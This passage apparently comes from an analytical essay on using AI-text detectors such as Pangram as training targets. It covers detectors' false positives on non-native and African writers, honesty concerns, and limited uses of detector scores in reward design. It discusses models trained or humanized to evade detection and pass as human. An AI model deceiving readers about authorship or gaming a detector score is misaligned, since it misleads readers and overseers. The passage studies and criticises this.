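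Some of these problems come from using a detector outside its intended range. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram's documentation excludes AI translations and reference lists, and warns about errors from extracting text from PDFs. A developer could avoid such material and score only complete texts of similar length, which would make the comparisons fairer, but they still would not measure quality.

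### Whether errors fall unevenly on some writers

If a detector mistakes some people's English for machine prose, training against it could teach a model to avoid that kind of English. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes the best-known evidence, a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. The detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and at least one detector flagged 89 of them. After ChatGPT had enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average rate fell to 11.6%. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang's later account, adds that the detectors were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders, but made more errors once ChatGPT had simplified the wording. Plain vocabulary seems to have made the detectors more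 likely to classify a text as AI-written.

Newer commercial detectors have a much better record. Emi reports that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.032% of 25,021 texts by non-native speakers, or about eight, and none of Liang's 91. The company ran this test itself, although it had kept those texts out of training. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

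Open detectors are far less consistent. Park and colleagues tested 13 of them on unedited manuscripts from before ChatGPT, and the share wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%. A RoBERTa classifier, the type that Nicks and colleagues used as a training target, flagged 93.1%. A model rewarded for evading such a classifier might learn to avoid formal academic English. Park and colleagues didn't test Pangram.

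Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial* argues that schools in former British colonies taught a correct, formal English that editors and detectors can mistake for machine prose. It discusses the Nigerian novelist Jerry Falade. His agents withdrew a manuscript after an offer of more than $2 million because they could no longer verify how it had developed. Falade denies using AI and says racial bias shaped the response. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, Olang describes a client who asked for a "more human touch" in a proposal that Olang had spent days writing.

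Tests on older texts are evidence against the claim that Pangram has this bias. Whitcomb reports that the blogger Cremieux ran 150 Pan African Review articles from before 2024 through Pangram, which flagged none, so its false positive rate on such articles is probably below about 2%. The share of the magazine's articles that Pangram flagged rose sharply in 2025 and 2026, and Spero told Cremieux that the company hadn't trained the detector on the magazine. Pangram also flagged the article that made the argument about colonial English, but this adds little evidence because the detector's reliability is in dispute.

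Chakrabarty makes a similar comparison for the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, who won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". Pangram classified stories he wrote in 2018 and 2021 as entirely human, but flagged almost all of the winning story. The earlier results suggest that his style alone doesn't trigger the detector, though they can't prove who wrote the later story. According to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), Kundizeza says the story is "entirely my work".

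Equal error rates wouldn't remove every source of unfairness, because people decide whose work to check. Bender sees the accusations as part of a longer pattern of requiring Black authors to meet impossible standards of proof. Emi acknowledges the related risk that teachers may check non-native students more often.

These students are also more likely to use AI to correct their English, Emi says. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of a set of human-written abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% of them after light editing by AI. These aren't strictly false positives, since a model had changed the text. But fewer than 4% of AI rewrites were still detectable after going through a humanizer, so writers who edited honestly ran a greater risk of being flagged than those who tried to evade detection.

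There is little evidence about other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes only anecdotal evidence that detectors falsely flag autistic writers, and *BAID* (2025), a benchmark covering dialect, age and other characteristics, says research on detector bias "remains sparse".

How much a detector's rare errors matter depends on what it is used for. Requarth cites a calculation by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who assumed a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. If teachers checked all the 500 to 1,000 pieces of work that a student submits at university, 5% to 10% of students would face a false accusation at some point. The same error rate would hardly affect a language model's average score.

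### Honesty and the reader's right to know

Training models to pass as human also makes it harder for readers to find out who wrote a text. This objection is about honesty, and it holds even if the training improves the prose. Whitcomb doesn't care whether people enjoy AI writing but calls presenting it as one's own work a form of fraud.

Pangram describes its purpose mainly in these terms. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the company wants a more honest internet, and Spero describes the company's task as "detecting whether something is an android or a human". Chris Best, a co-founder of the publishing platform Substack, gave a similar reason for adopting the detector, saying that trust in authorship suffers when readers have to wonder whether a text is real.

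Pangram has sometimes linked honesty with quality. In 2024 it said it was building its model to protect the internet from "inauthentic, deceptive, and low-quality content", and it now says that humanizers make AI text less comprehensible and less accurate. If humanizers stopped doing this damage, readers would have less reason to complain about the prose, but they would be even less able to tell whether AI wrote it.

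One reply is that people can disclose their use of AI without a detector. Substack lets publishers describe how they made a post, and Rogers used AI extensively for *Writing Quality After AI* and explained each step. Readers of a labelled text aren't deceived, however human it sounds. But voluntary labels don't stop writers who want to deceive, who can also use a model trained to pass as human. Bender would have preferred mandatory watermarks, hidden marks that identify machine text at its source, with large penalties for systems that don't add them.

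Another reply is that training for better prose can also make models harder to detect, as fine-tuning on authors' books did. Either way, readers lose the same information about whether a model wrote the text, but only a developer who trains for evasion intends that loss. A developer who trains on good books could still add a watermark or a label.

Detection also causes problems for honest writers. *The Week* quotes Alex Kirshner of *Slate*, who runs his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten sentences "in hopes of satisfying this new integrity god". The score has become a target for him too, and nothing in the process ensures that the new sentences are better.

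### Four limited uses

A detector is easiest to justify as a diagnostic, which developers use only to find habits for readers to judge. A developer compares passages with high and low AI scores, lists the habits that separate them, and runs blind comparisons in which readers see the same passage with and without each habit. Identifying the habits is difficult with a neural classifier that returns a single number. The features that Clark and colleagues counted would be good candidates, since there is already a reason to think they make reading harder.

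A developer could also keep a detector as a held-out check and never train on its score. After an unexpected jump towards human, the developer could read the texts for broken grammar or odd punctuation, and after a shift towards AI, for new stock phrases. Neither would count as a change in quality until readers had confirmed it. The check needs a fixed version of the detector, texts of similar length and evidence that the detector doesn't share the weaknesses of any used in training. The developer also can't use it to decide which version of the model to release, because repeatedly choosing the version with the best score would turn the check into a target. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy at identifying the sources of prose and ideas correlated at 0.94 with their general capability, so stronger general-purpose models could provide new checks as old ones become less reliable.

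Using the score as one term beside a direct measure of quality requires more evidence, because it changes what the model learns. The reward could be

quality rating + w × human score

with a KL penalty as before. If the quality rating runs from 1 to 10 and the human score from 0 to 1, w is the number of quality points the developer will give up to move a text from certainly machine to certainly human. At w = 2, a passing text rated 6 beats a failing text rated 7.5. To justify any value above zero, the developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with the term and one without, and show that blind readers prefer the first. The quality measure must also be hard to exploit, unlike the similarity term in Ranganath and Ramesh's reward.

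Using a detector's human score as the only training target would require the most evidence. The developer would have to show that the highest-scoring texts the model can learn to produce are also good, across the tasks it will be used for and at the intended strength of training. A correlation between score and quality in ordinary text would not be enough. Readers would have to judge both long and short texts, and someone would have to check facts separately because a detector can't. The developer would also need another way to tell readers that a machine wrote the text.
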